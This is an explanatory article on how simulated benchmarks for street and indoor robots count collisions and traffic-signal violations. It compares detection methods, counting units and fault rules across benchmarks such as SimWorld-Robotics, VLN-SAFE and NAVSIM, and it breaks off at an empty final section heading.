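# Counting collisions and traffic-signal violations in simulated tests of robots on city streets

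## How a robot's safety is scored in a simulated city

An embodied agent is an AI system that perceives and acts through a body, real or simulated. Examples include a delivery robot on a sidewalk and a language model that steers a walking figure through a computer-generated street. Transport researchers class the small machines among these as micromobility, which *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines as lightweight machines of up to 350 kg and 45 km/h that move in public space, such as delivery robots, robot dogs, humanoids and electric wheelchairs. These machines share the pavement with pedestrians and sometimes have to cross a road. Testing them on real streets could injure pedestrians, so much of the testing happens in simulators. Simulated tests measure how often the robot reaches its goal, how often it hits something,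 and sometimes how often it violates a traffic signal.

### What a simulator does

*SimWorld* (Ren, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator that runs on Unreal Engine 5, software that game studios use to draw and animate 3D worlds. Objects have a visible surface, which appears in camera images, and a collision mesh, an invisible solid shape that the physics engine uses to detect contact. Time advances in small fixed ticks. At each tick, the engine applies Newton's laws to moving objects, checks which meshes touch, and adjusts the objects' motion so that a robot stops at a wall instead of sliding through it.

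The engine also renders the scene from the robot's viewpoint and returns images. These usually include a colour picture, and often a depth image (the distance to each point in view) and a segmentation image (a label for each region, such as building or road). The agent uses the images to pick an action, and the engine carries it out over many ticks and returns new images. This loop repeats until the trip is over.

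The engine tracks every mesh at every tick, so it can detect contacts that a bystander on a real street would miss. Someone still has to write a rule for which contacts count as collisions, and for whether a robot that leans on a bench for three seconds has hit it once or 180 times, once for each tick.

One simulated trip from a start to a goal is an episode. It ends when the agent arrives, fails, or runs out of time or steps. The usual headline figure is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches its goal. With $s_i = 1$ for an episode that ends in arrival and $s_i = 0$ for any other, the success rate over $N$ episodes is

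$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

The formula does not account for what happens on the way, so a robot that collides with six pedestrians and then stops at the right door scores 1, while one that waits harmlessly at the kerb until time runs out scores 0. The safe success rate is stricter and counts only episodes in which the robot arrives with no recorded safety event.

### SimWorld-Robotics and its three counts

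*SimWorld-Robotics* (Zhuang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) extends the SimWorld engine into a test for robots on city streets. A program generates each city. It lays out a road network, places buildings along the roads, scatters trees, cones, benches and parked vehicles along the sidewalks, and then adds moving cars and pedestrians. Testers can therefore make as many cities as they like and include buildings that were left out of training, which make up a third of the buildings in the test cities. The moving cars and pedestrians follow preset routes and obey the traffic lights.

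The robot has four legs, a camera close to the ground and a built-in compass. Each task gives it two to four instructions, one at a time. Each instruction pairs a sentence, such as "Turn left at the intersection and you should see this view," with a picture of what the robot should see after following it. A task takes about 500 metres and 250 steps on average. The robot can move in four directions, make a quarter turn, stand still, or declare the current instruction done. A wrong declaration ends the episode as a failure. To succeed, the robot must stop near the correct landmark building and face it.

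There are 200 easy tasks and 200 hard ones. In the easy tasks the streets are empty apart from the buildings. The hard tasks add street obstacles, pedestrians and vehicles, and with them three safety counts:

- Static collision counts contacts between the robot and things that do not move, such as buildings and trees.
- Dynamic collision counts contacts with things that do, such as pedestrians and vehicles.
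- Traffic light violation counts the times the robot fails to obey a traffic signal. An appendix makes the unit more exact: it is the number of actions that break the traffic-light rules.

The first two are averages, and so is the third, as the decimals in its column show. The definitions set no minimum force or minimum gap between contacts, and they don't consider who was at fault.

Zhuang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Alibaba's QwenVL 72B on the hard tasks. All three are vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text.

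| Model | Static collisions | Dynamic collisions | Traffic light violations | Success rate (%) | Distance progress (%) | Instructions completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.92 | 10.37 | 3.02 | 2.08 | 24.83 | 34.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.21 | 4.29 | 7.875 | 0 | 29.87 | 32.29 |
| QwenVL 72B | 5.0 | 11.73 | 2.86 | 0 | 21.97 | 23.86 |

Distance progress is the fraction by which the robot has reduced its distance to the goal by the end of the episode. A robot that starts 500 metres away and finishes 375 metres away has made 25% progress, and one that finishes farther away than it started scores zero.

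None of the three models was safest on every measure. GPT-4o hit the fewest fixed objects, Gemini hit the fewest moving ones, and QwenVL broke the fewest signals but collided most often with both kinds of object. Adding the counts together doesn't settle which was safest, because GPT-4o's total of 15.31 events is almost the same as Gemini's 15.375, even though GPT-4o ran into pedestrians and vehicles more than twice as often. A good deal of Gemini's total also came from an agent that froze inside the intersection whenever it noticed a red light. All of these counts come from trips that mostly went wrong early, with the robot ending no more than about 30% closer to its goal.

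The success column carries almost no information. GPT-4o scored 0 on the easy tasks, where the streets were empty, and 2.08% on the hard ones, which is not good evidence that traffic helps. That 2.08% isn't a whole number of tasks out of 200, but it would be two out of 96. The confidence interval that Zhuang and colleagues give for GPT-4o's zero on the easy tasks (0 to 3.85%) also fits about 96 episodes. So the gap between the first row and the other two is probably a couple of episodes.

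Each forward move covers 5 metres, and the model may order several moves after a single look, both of which can affect the collision counts. The prompt that Zhuang and colleagues print gives five forward moves in a row as an example for a clear path, which would take the robot 25 metres along the sidewalk based on one set of images. The same prompt mentions obstacles and intersections but not traffic lights, and its list of valid actions omits standing still, though the task allows it. If the hard runs used that wording, some of the violations are due to the prompt as much as to the model.

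Newer models have superseded all three of these, so the table doesn't show what AI systems can do on a street today. It also left out the strongest candidates at the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-pro had the best success rate on the easy tasks, 8.3%, but Zhuang and colleagues excluded reasoning models from the hard tasks because they take too long to answer while traffic is moving. The table still illustrates the scoring method well, with one column for arrival, three for harm, and no rule for weighing them against each other.

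### What other street simulators record

Other groups have built simulated streets and score safety differently. *MetaUrban* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) generates sidewalks full of clutter and pedestrians for delivery robots and wheelchairs. Much the same group then built URBAN-SIM, the platform in the 2025 micromobility paper, to train and test four kinds of robot. *UrbanVerse* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) turns videos of city walks and drives into 3D scenes. *UrbanGround* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts language-model agents into a model of Hong Kong made from the city's own 3D survey data. *VehicleArena* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models as drivers of passenger cars, so it covers roads rather than sidewalks, but it scores more recent models than the others do.

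| Simulator | What counts as success | What it records about contact | Other safety records |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimWorld-Robotics, Zhuang and colleagues | Stopping at the right building and facing it | Average number of static and of dynamic collisions | Actions that break a traffic light |
| MetaUrban, Wu and colleagues | Completing 95% of the route within 1,000 steps | One point of cost for each time step in contact, fixed and moving objects together | Respect for personal space, in tasks with pedestrians |
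| URBAN-SIM, Wu and colleagues | Arriving | Share of time in contact with any object | Share of time on walkable ground |
| UrbanVerse, Liu and colleagues | Arriving without a collision | Share of episode time in contact with any obstacle | None |
| UrbanGround, Ju and colleagues | Reaching the goal, in navigation tasks | Collisions and pedestrian positions, logged at every step | Movement off the pedestrian network |
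| VehicleArena, Yang and colleagues | Arriving before a deadline | Collision events that involve the tested car | Deductions for broken driving rules; effects on other traffic |

URBAN-SIM and UrbanVerse define success differently. In URBAN-SIM, a wheeled delivery robot from the company Coco reached its goal in 51.95% of episodes with fixed obstacles, but it spent 31% of the time touching something. UrbanVerse reports 41.9% success for a simulated wheeled robot in its artist-designed test scenes, where a single collision rules out success. The scenes also differ, but even on identical streets these rates wouldn't show which robot was better.

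The share of time a robot spends in contact with obstacles also doesn't show how many times it collided. Wu and colleagues found that among fixed obstacles their humanoid reached its destination slightly more often than their quadruped (77.86% against 76.13%) but was in contact for more of the time (13% against 8%). That 13% could be one long scrape along a wall or dozens of separate knocks. MetaUrban's cost metric has the same ambiguity, and it also doesn't separate contact with bins from contact with people.

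UrbanVerse defines collision time as the fraction of an episode that the robot spends in contact, but under the rules in the same appendix, each episode ends as soon as the robot collides, which leaves hardly any time to be in contact. In the trials on real streets, which had three runs per route, the collision-time entries for individual routes are always 0, 33.3, 66.7 or 100. These are the possible values for the percentage of three runs with a collision, so the column seems to report that percentage, at least for the real streets.

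Sidewalk simulators mostly don't count traffic-signal violations. MetaUrban, URBAN-SIM and UrbanVerse leave them out of their navigation measures, so a robot could cross every road on red without hurting its score, as long as no car touched it. UrbanGround comes closer to measuring such violations by checking whether the agent has left the pedestrian network. Using this check, Ju and colleagues found that agents sometimes answered a question about their surroundings correctly but still wandered off the walkable paths. Their simulation also pauses while the model computes, so a slow model isn't penalized for the delay that kept reasoning models out of SimWorld-Robotics' hard tasks.

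VehicleArena has the clearest case of a perfect collision record that means little. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had no collisions in any of the 112 tasks, but it arrived in only 20.0% of the single-agent tasks and 9.4% of those with several AI drivers. Its average speed of 11.4 km/h was the lowest of the nine models. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the car making too little progress before the deadline. Slowness doesn't fully explain a clean record, though, because MIMO-V2.6-Pro also had no collisions while averaging 16.8 km/h and arriving in 40.0% of the single-agent tasks and 62.5% of those with several AI drivers.

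In MetaUrban's sidewalk tests, too, a low collision cost went with little progress, which gives a robot few chances to hit anyone. Among moving pedestrians, robots trained with the method that had the lowest collision cost, 0.26, reached their goal in 5% of episodes. Robots trained with ordinary reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) reached it in 34%, with a collision cost of 0.66.

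A car can cause harm without hitting anything, for example by blocking the road, and a count of its collisions doesn't measure that harm. Yang and colleagues tested several AI drivers in matched runs in VehicleArena. With every model, a smaller share of the surrounding vehicles reached their destinations than when the simulator's own traffic controller drove the car.

A low count of collisions and signal violations shows that a robot is safe only if several conditions hold. The log must record each contact that matters, and record it only once. It must distinguish a robot walking into a pedestrian from a pedestrian walking into a robot, and a brush of the sleeve from a blow that knocks someone down. The signal rule must identify dangerous crossings. The robot must have travelled far enough, among enough people, to have had a real chance of hitting them. Because the count describes simulated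 people on simulated streets, someone must also show that real people and streets behave the same way.

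## What counts as one collision

A collision count depends on how the simulator detects contact and how the scoring program adds up contacts. Changing either method can change a robot's score by a large factor, even if the robot moves the same way.

### How a simulator detects contact

The most direct way to count collisions is to use the physics engine's contact checks. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to test AI models that walk delivery routes through SimWorld cities. The engine keeps running totals of the agent's contacts with people, objects, buildings and vehicles. The scoring program reads the totals before and after each decision and each action, and records any increase as collisions.

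A simulation can only detect contact between the shapes it contains, and these may be crude. *SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of sidewalk delivery robots, replaces each pedestrian with an upright cylinder of 0.3 m radius and checks for contact outside the physics engine, which saves computing time. Most people are much thinner from chest to back than the cylinder's 60 cm width, so the test can record a hit on someone the robot would have cleared. The cylinder also has no arms, so a robot can pass through an outstretched hand without the test recording a hit.

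Sometimes an engine's collision total doesn't rise even though something has clearly stopped the robot. As a fallback, RT-SAFE records one collision with a nearby person or object if a move ends short of its target and the matching total hasn't risen. This catches contacts that the engine missed, but it could also record a collision with a pedestrian who was only standing beside whatever blocked the robot. RT-SAFE has no fallback for buildings, so it counts a building collision only when the engine's total rises.

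A cheaper method compares bounding boxes, the rectangles that enclose each vehicle as seen from above. Suo, Regalado and colleagues (2021), in *TrafficSim*, used it to score simulated traffic that they had trained on recordings from North American cities. The labelled rectangles in those recordings are slightly larger than the real vehicles, so the method sometimes found collisions in real traffic where none had happened. Suo and colleagues therefore ignore small overlaps. They measure the overlap of rectangles $A$ and $B$ as intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover, and record a collision only when it exceeds 0.1:

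$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)} > 0.1 .$$

This tolerance allows a substantial overlap before a collision counts. Two cars that are each 4.5 m long and 2 m wide reach an IoU of 0.1 only when they share about 1.6 square metres, which is an overlap of 36 cm side by side or 82 cm nose to tail. The rule therefore probably excludes some real bumps along with the false ones. It also doesn't work for pedestrians. A person's 60 by 60 cm rectangle that lies wholly inside the car's has an IoU of just 0.04, so a sidewalk test that used the same threshold would never record a car driving over someone.

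The interval between checks also affects whether a collision is counted. TrafficSim compares the rectangles every half second. In that time, two such cars meeting head-on, each travelling at 36 km/h, move 10 metres relative to each other. Their rectangles overlap for only 9 of those metres, so the cars could pass through each other undetected between two checks.

Some simulators don't model contact physics for the robot. Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, instead uses a navigation mesh, which is a map of the floor area where a cylinder the size of the robot can stand. When a step would take the robot off this map, Habitat changes where the step ends. Depending on the setting, the robot either slides along the edge of the map ("sliding") or stays roughly where it was ("blocking").

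Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, built a benchmark called VLN-SAFE on this mechanism. They call a step a collision step when the map has cut it short:

$$\kappa_{\rho,t} = \mathbf{1}\left[\,\|p_t' - p_t\|^2 + 10^{-5} < \|p_t^{\star} - p_t\|^2\,\right].$$

Here $p_t$ is the robot's position before step $t$, $p_t^{\star}$ is where the command would have taken it, and $p_t'$ is where Habitat puts it. The subscript $\rho$ marks the setting, sliding or blocking, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. So $\kappa_{\rho,t}=1$ means the robot travelled less far than it was told to. The constant $10^{-5}$ is so small that, for a step of 25 cm, a shortfall of about 0.02 mm is enough to set the flag.

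The map check is therefore very sensitive to walls but misses anything the map leaves out, such as a person walking past. It can also record false contact. Pham and colleagues found map edges where the scene had no visible surface, so the check recorded a collision where the robot's depth camera showed open space. Only forward steps can set the flag, so turning on the spot never counts as contact.

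The crudest test, used in some programs for this kind of navigation, records a collision when the robot orders a step forward but its position hardly changes. Pham and colleagues reproduced the test with a threshold of 0.1 mm. It detects a robot stuck against a wall but misses nearly every glancing contact when sliding is allowed, because a sliding robot still moves. Depending on the agent, the test found no collision in 77.7% to 87.6% of the episodes in which the map check had recorded contact. In a simulator with realistic wheels, it could also record a false collision when a robot's wheels spin on a wet kerb.

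### From contacts to a number

Suppose that a robot rubs along a wall for 3 seconds, and that the simulator checks for contact ten times a second. Let $c_t$ be 1 if check $t$ finds contact and 0 if it doesn't, with $c_0=0$. Over an episode of $T$ checks, three common scores are

$$\text{time steps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t, \qquad \text{events}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t\,(1-c_{t-1}), \qquad \text{unsafe episode}=\max_t c_t .$$

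The first formula gives the robot a count of 30. The second gives 1 because it counts only the checks at which contact begins. The third gives "one unsafe episode". If the log identifies the objects that the robot has struck, a program can also count the distinct objects, which in this case gives 1, the wall.

Small changes to the scenario make the scores differ even more. In the table's middle column, the same robot loses contact with the wall twice, for a tenth of a second each time. In the last column, a different robot bumps into three pedestrians, one after another, touching each for a tenth of a second.

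| Counting unit | Rubs along a wall for 3 s | Same, but loses touch twice | Bumps three pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time steps in contact | 30 | 28 | 3 |
| Collision events | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Objects struck | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Unsafe episodes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting time steps makes the robot that scraped the wall look ten times worse than the one that hit three people. Counting objects gives the wall robot one collision and the other robot three. Counting events gives them the same score, because each bounce against the wall counts as a new contact. A cooldown, which is a minimum time between contacts that the program counts separately, would fix the event count, but it could also merge the three pedestrians into one collision if it ignores who was hit. Counting people struck seems closest to what matters on a sidewalk, though a robot that rammed the same person five times would still score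 only one collision.

Another drawback of counting time steps is that the result depends on how often the program checks for a collision. The 3-second scrape would score 6 if the program checked every half second, as TrafficSim does, and 600 if it checked at every 0.005-second physics step in SidewalkBench. Neither platform counts time steps, but MetaUrban does in its cost. URBAN-SIM removes the dependence by dividing by the length of the episode.

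Suo and colleagues count each vehicle at most once per simulated scene, no matter how many others it overlaps or for how long. Their text describes the total as the number of vehicles in collision, but their printed formula compares each vehicle only with those later in the list, so a crash between two cars adds one to the total, not two. This may be a mistake, and it would roughly halve the collision rate in scenes where cars crash in pairs.

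Other tests avoid counting repeats by stopping after a collision. UrbanVerse, from Liu and colleagues, ends an episode at the first contact, and SidewalkBench treats a collision as failure in its short tests of 10 to 20 metres. This limits each episode to one collision, but it doesn't show whether the robot would have gone on to hit anything else. On SidewalkBench routes of over 100 metres, Liu and colleagues instead move the robot to the nearest waypoint on the route after each failure and add one to the count. A long scrape then counts as a single failure, unless the waypoint is just in front of the same obstacle and the robot drives into it again.

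### Repeated contacts in RT-SAFE

Xu and colleagues publish their rule for repeated contacts: "no general temporal cooldown or actor-identity deduplication is applied." A second contact counts however soon it follows the first, even if it is with the same person. If the engine's total rises by five during one action, five collisions are recorded for the agent. Sustained contact can also raise the total repeatedly, so the total doesn't reliably show how many separate collisions occurred or how many people were hit.

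Under this counting method, Grok-4.6 averaged 76.3 contacts with people per trip in the hardest setting. That total could come from dozens of pedestrians or from a handful who kept walking into a robot that stood in their way. Repeated contacts also increase with waiting time, because a slow model leaves a pedestrian pressed against the robot for longer.

Claude Fable 5.1's results fit this explanation. It had 25.4 collisions per trip in the easy setting and 18.9 in the hard one, although the hard setting keeps all the pedestrians of the easy one and adds more. This would be surprising if each person could count only once. With no limit on repeats, a few encounters in which someone got stuck against the robot could raise the easy average enough to explain the difference. Ordinary variation between runs may also contribute.

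The rule treats types of contact differently, which distorts comparisons between them. Contact with a vehicle ends the episode, so it can hardly happen more than once per trip. When the robot contacts a building during an action, the simulator moves it back to its last clear position, and three decisions in a row with a building contact end the episode. Contacts with people have no such limit, and they make up about 94% of all collisions across the eight models in the hard setting, partly because of these stopping rules. After an action that leads to contact, the robot also spends 6 seconds recovering, and any new contacts during that time count as well.

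RT-SAFE does merge repeats for hazards and signal violations. It counts a puddle or an oil patch once when the robot enters it, and again only if the robot returns after moving more than 4.5 metres away. It counts a signal violation once per crossing. But a robot that stands against a pedestrian can add many collisions to the total. Applying the 4.5-metre rule to each pedestrian separately would give a total much closer to the number of encounters.

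The safe success rate is the same with or without a cooldown, since a single contact is enough to disqualify an episode. The average collision counts are less trustworthy, including those from SimWorld-Robotics, which runs on the same engine and has no stated rule for repeated contacts. The 10.37 dynamic collisions that Zhuang and colleagues report for GPT-4o could be contacts with ten different people or repeated contacts with one.

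### What VLN-SAFE found

VLN-SAFE shows how much these choices matter when the robots and routes stay the same. Pham and colleagues ran six published agents through 1,839 episodes in static 3D scans of real building interiors. The agent follows a written instruction, such as to go downstairs, turn left and stop by the kitchen table, choosing its steps and turns from camera images. It succeeds if it stops within 3 metres of the goal, measured along the walkable route, in no more than 500 actions.

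Seq2Seq and CMA are baseline agents from 2020. StreamVLN and OmniNav are newer models that turn images and language directly into movements, and ETPNav and ETP-R1 plan over a network of waypoints. Every agent ran the same episodes under both sliding, the usual setting in this field, and blocking. The figures below are percentages.

| Agent | Success, sliding | Success, blocking | Successes with contact, sliding | Successes with contact, blocking | Contact episodes that the failure-to-move test missed, sliding |
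|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | 64.6 | 50.5 | 41.7 | 42.3 | 77.7 |
| ETPNav | 56.9 | 41.5 | 40.2 | 31.8 | 85.0 |
| OmniNav | 67.5 | 31.4 | 56.8 | 48.4 | 87.6 |
| StreamVLN | 56.0 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 17.6 | 80.3 |
| CMA | 30.2 | 12.1 | 40.9 | 23.3 | 83.9 |
| Seq2Seq | 22.1 | 10.4 | 41.5 | 20.9 | 85.4 |

Under sliding, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful episodes contained at least one collision step. Pham and colleagues call these dirty successes. OmniNav had the highest success rate, 67.5%, and also the largest share of dirty successes. If only episodes without contact count, its success rate drops to about 29% and it ranks fourth, behind ETP-R1, StreamVLN and ETPNav.

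The first contact in a dirty success usually came well before arrival, at a median of 32% to 46% of the way through the episode, depending on the agent. ETP-R1 averaged five collision steps per dirty success. On a second set of 1,223 episodes with longer routes, where Pham and colleagues tested only the two waypoint planners, nearly four in five successes involved contact.

The share of successes counted as dirty depends heavily on how collisions are detected. Under sliding, 41.7% of ETP-R1's successes were dirty by the map check, but only 6.4% were by the failure-to-move test on the same trips. A reader who saw only the second figure would conclude that ETP-R1 rarely touches anything.

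Blocking lowered every agent's success rate by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points, and OmniNav lost more than half of its successes. A robot that clips a door frame glides past it under sliding but stops under blocking, and many agents then order the same step again and again. The share of episodes in which the agent got stuck, meaning it ordered at least five forward steps in a row without moving, rose from 4.2–6.3% under sliding to 43.4–70.5% under blocking. Among the papers they surveyed with standard results in this field, Pham and colleagues found only three that state which setting they used. Published success rates from the others are hard to compare, since the setting alone can change an agent's success rate by more than the difference between a good agent and a mediocre one.

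Blocking also raised the average share of an episode's actions that were collision steps, from between 4.0% and 8.0% to between 13.9% and 62.4%. Yet for five of the six agents, a smaller share of the successes contained contact, because contact now caused failure. Of the episodes that were dirty successes under sliding, between 44% and 91% failed under blocking, compared with 11% to 42% of the clean ones. A safety figure that covers only successful trips can therefore improve because collisions have become more harmful to the robot's progress.

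The choice between counting steps and counting events matters just as much here, because it changes which agent looks worse. A collision event in VLN-SAFE is an unbroken run of collision steps. Under blocking, CMA averaged 299.8 collision steps per episode in only 3.63 events, or about 83 failed steps in a row each time. StreamVLN averaged fewer steps (201.5) but almost 13 times as many events (46.78). It broke off after about four failed steps, presumably to turn, and then ran into something again.

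Pham and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to reduce collisions. They built a guard, a small program between the agent and the simulator that vetoes forward steps that look likely to end in contact. It uses the depth camera and a memory of places where the robot has already got stuck. After a veto, it turns the robot towards a clear path, takes a step, and returns control to the agent. For the five agents they tested under blocking, the guard removed between 62% and 98% of collision steps and raised success by 6.9 to 29.3 points. Under sliding, where robots seldom get stuck, success stayed about the same, but the share of episodes that succeeded without contact rose by 4.1 to 12.4 points.

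Collision events didn't fall along with collision steps. For CMA under blocking, steps dropped from 299.8 to 6.3 while events rose from 3.63 to 5.78, because the guard had broken a few very long contacts into several short ones. Events also rose for ETPNav and OmniNav. Pham and colleagues note that more than half of the remaining events lay within 12 actions of another one, and that merging these brings every agent's event count below what it was without the guard. That comparison is fair only if events in the runs without the guard are merged the same way. Still, it is hard to see 300 collision steps as safer than six, and Pham and colleagues sensibly advise reporting steps and events together. They also want papers to state the sliding setting and to use the simulator's own flag to detect contact.

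The percentages don't transfer to sidewalks because the scenes are indoors, the map check doesn't cover anything that moves, and the robot is a cylinder with no weight. Real wheels that meet a wall at an angle might scrape along it, stall or climb the kerb, and neither of Habitat's settings covers all of these outcomes. Pham and colleagues developed the guard with blocking because they consider it the more cautious setting for a robot meant for real use, but they have not tested the guard on a physical robot. Their flag also doesn't record force, speed, damage or what the robot touched. They warn that VLN-SAFE "measures contact-related behavior rather than certifying physical safety", so an agent with no collision steps would have shown only that it can keep to the walkable part of a map.

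## Fixed objects, moving objects and who is to blame

To avoid a wall, a robot has to see it, allow for its own width and steer in time, so static collisions mostly reveal errors of perception and steering. Pedestrians, however, move while the robot is acting. If a robot walks at 1 m/s, one 5-metre move in SimWorld-Robotics takes 5 seconds, during which a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s covers 7 metres. So the robot also has to predict where the pedestrian is going and work out which of them should give way. A dynamic collision can therefore come from bad prediction or a failure to yield, as well as from poor perception or steering.

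Separate counts for fixed and moving objects help a developer find the error. If a robot encounters bins and pedestrians about equally often and hits both, it probably has trouble detecting objects or steering. If it hits only pedestrians, it probably detects them but predicts their movements incorrectly.

### Objects that fit neither label well

A program can label a collision by the kind of object (a person, a bench) or by whether the object was moving at the moment of contact. The two methods classify some common collisions differently.

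A robot that hits a parked car has failed to see it or steer around it, whereas one that hits the car a second after it pulls out has more likely failed to expect the movement. SimWorld-Robotics has both parked and moving vehicles, but Zhuang and colleagues' definitions don't make clear whether hitting a parked one counts as a collision with a fixed object or a moving one.

A person standing still is no harder to avoid than a lamp post, so if we classified collisions by motion, hitting either one would be a static collision. We would then count injuries to people together with scraped walls, even though a person might step backwards at any moment. *SocNavBench* (2021), a simulated test of robots among pedestrians, avoids the problem by separating collisions with pedestrians from collisions with the environment.

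A dropped scooter has no rider whose movements the robot could predict. It is hard to avoid because it lies low and at an odd angle, so "static" is the useful label for it. A program that sorts objects by type might still label it a vehicle.

When a robot stops and someone walks into it, both methods classify the collision as dynamic. But the robot may have made no mistake, unless it should not have stopped there. Neither label shows whose movement caused the contact, so some tests add a rule about fault.

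### How driving tests assign fault

The most explicit fault rules come from tests of self-driving cars. NAVSIM is a test in which a driving system plans a path from camera images, and a simulated car then follows that path for four seconds among recorded traffic. The other road users repeat what they did in the recording and can't respond to the car. For this reason, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, penalize only at-fault collisions. A collision is at fault in any of three cases:

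- The car hits a stationary bounding box.
- The car's front hits anything that the recording's labels include.
- The car's side is involved in a collision while the car is in an intersection or in multiple lanes.

The collision score is then

$$\text{score}_{\text{NC}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{no at-fault collision}\\ 0.5 & \text{one at-fault collision with a static class of object}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

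This score multiplies the rest of the car's result, so hitting one traffic cone halves the result and hitting one pedestrian reduces it to zero. Whether the object is moving helps to determine fault, but the penalty depends on the kind of object, so hitting a parked car carries the same penalty as hitting a moving one.

NAVSIM's scoring closely follows that of nuPlan, a larger test built from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving in four cities. Under nuPlan's documentation (2023), a collision counts against the car only if the car should have prevented it. A collision doesn't count if the car was stopped, if a moving vehicle hit it from behind, or if a moving vehicle hit its side while the car was fully within one lane. NAVSIM's written rule has no exemption for a stopped car, although its program may well have kept the one from nuPlan.

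CARLA, another driving simulator, counts some rear-end collisions against the tested car that nuPlan wouldn't. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program whose main failures in CARLA included being hit from behind by other cars in scenarios where someone runs a red light.

Rules like these also need a way to tell a front collision from a side collision. The method in Woven Planet's *l5kit.evaluation.metrics module*, part of a software library for driving research, measures how much of each edge of the car lies inside the other vehicle and picks the longest overlap. Suppose a car clips a slower one with 0.8 m of its front edge while closing at 36 km/h. If the program checks for contact ten times a second, the overlap may be up to 1 m deep when it is first detected. Once it is deeper than 0.8 m, the longest overlap is along the side, so the program records a side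 collision. A rule that excuses side collisions within a lane would then excuse about one in five such crashes, solely because of when the check happened.

### The car rule on a sidewalk

The table applies NAVSIM's written rule to a sidewalk robot.

| Case | At fault? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robot runs into a parked car | Yes, stationary box | 0 |
| Parked car pulls out and the robot's front hits it | Yes, front collision | 0 |
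| Parked car pulls out and hits the robot's side | Only in an intersection or multiple lanes | 0 or 1 |
| Robot's side brushes a person standing still | Yes, stationary box | 0 |
| Robot hits a dropped scooter | Yes, stationary box | 0.5 as a generic object, 0 as a vehicle or bicycle |
| Robot stops and someone walks into its front | Yes as written, no under nuPlan's exemption | 0 or 1 |
| Robot stops and someone walks into its back | No | 1 |

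Most of these verdicts are reasonable, but the rule relies on facts about cars that don't hold for sidewalk robots. Sidewalks have no lanes. If the map treats the whole sidewalk as one lane, the robot is never at fault for a side collision with a moving pedestrian, even if the robot turned and hit them.

Cars also mostly travel in the direction they face, so a rule about the front bumper is a fair substitute for one about movement. But the robot in SimWorld-Robotics can step left, right and backwards. If it backed into a passing pedestrian, it would not be blamed under the front-bumper rule because the contact was at its rear. A sidewalk rule would work better if it were based on the robot's direction of travel at contact.

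Blaming the robot for every front collision makes sense on roads, where drivers should keep a gap to the car ahead. But on a crowded sidewalk, people constantly cut across half a metre in front of each other, and a slow robot can't always avoid contact.

The exemption for stopped vehicles causes the opposite problem by rewarding robots that freeze. The Gemini agent that froze inside intersections in SimWorld-Robotics would not be at fault for anything that hit it there. The exemption would also clear a robot that halted directly in front of a jogger, or one that stood still because its model was still choosing a move.

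*Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) proposes two measures for robots among people that don't depend on lanes or bumpers. Responsibility is each party's share in resolving a potential conflict, and engagement is how much a party's actions make the conflict worse. If a robot holds its course and a pedestrian steps aside, no collision occurs, but the pedestrian gets the credit for avoiding it. The paper tests both measures in simulated head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, groups of three, and random crowds.

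### How simulated traffic changes the count

In replayed traffic, every other car and person follows a recorded path whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it. The fault rule excuses that crash, but not every crash caused by the replay. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) point out in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* that the recording contains only what the original car could see. A vehicle can therefore suddenly appear just in front of the tested car, which is then blamed for hitting it.

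Reactive traffic responds to the tested car. In nuPlan, the usual reactive vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead, and the speed $\Delta v$ at which that gap is closing:

$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}} .$$

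Here $v_0$ is the driver's desired speed and $s^*$ is the desired gap. The constants $a$, $b$ and $\delta$ control how the car accelerates and brakes, $s_0$ is a minimum gap, and $T$ is a time gap. Dauner and colleagues list $s_0=1$ m, $T=1.5$ s, $a=1$ m/s² and $b=3$ m/s² for a driving program built on this formula.

Suppose an IDM car is travelling at its preferred 10 m/s when the tested car cuts in 12 m ahead at 8 m/s. The IDM car's desired gap is now about 22 m, so it brakes at 3.3 m/s² and avoids a collision. A replayed car would not respond to the merge, and would hit the tested car six seconds later if neither car changed speed. nuPlan's fault rule would discard that crash as a rear collision, so an at-fault count misses the careless merge whether the other traffic is replayed or controlled by IDM.

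IDM traffic can also cause collisions. The formula uses only the vehicle ahead in the same lane, so an IDM car doesn't react to a neighbour changing lanes until the neighbour is already in its way. Pedestrians and cyclists don't react at all, even in nuPlan's reactive mode. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, explains that their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. This is a serious limitation for using the method on sidewalks, where most encounters are with pedestrians.

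### Controlled comparisons of traffic

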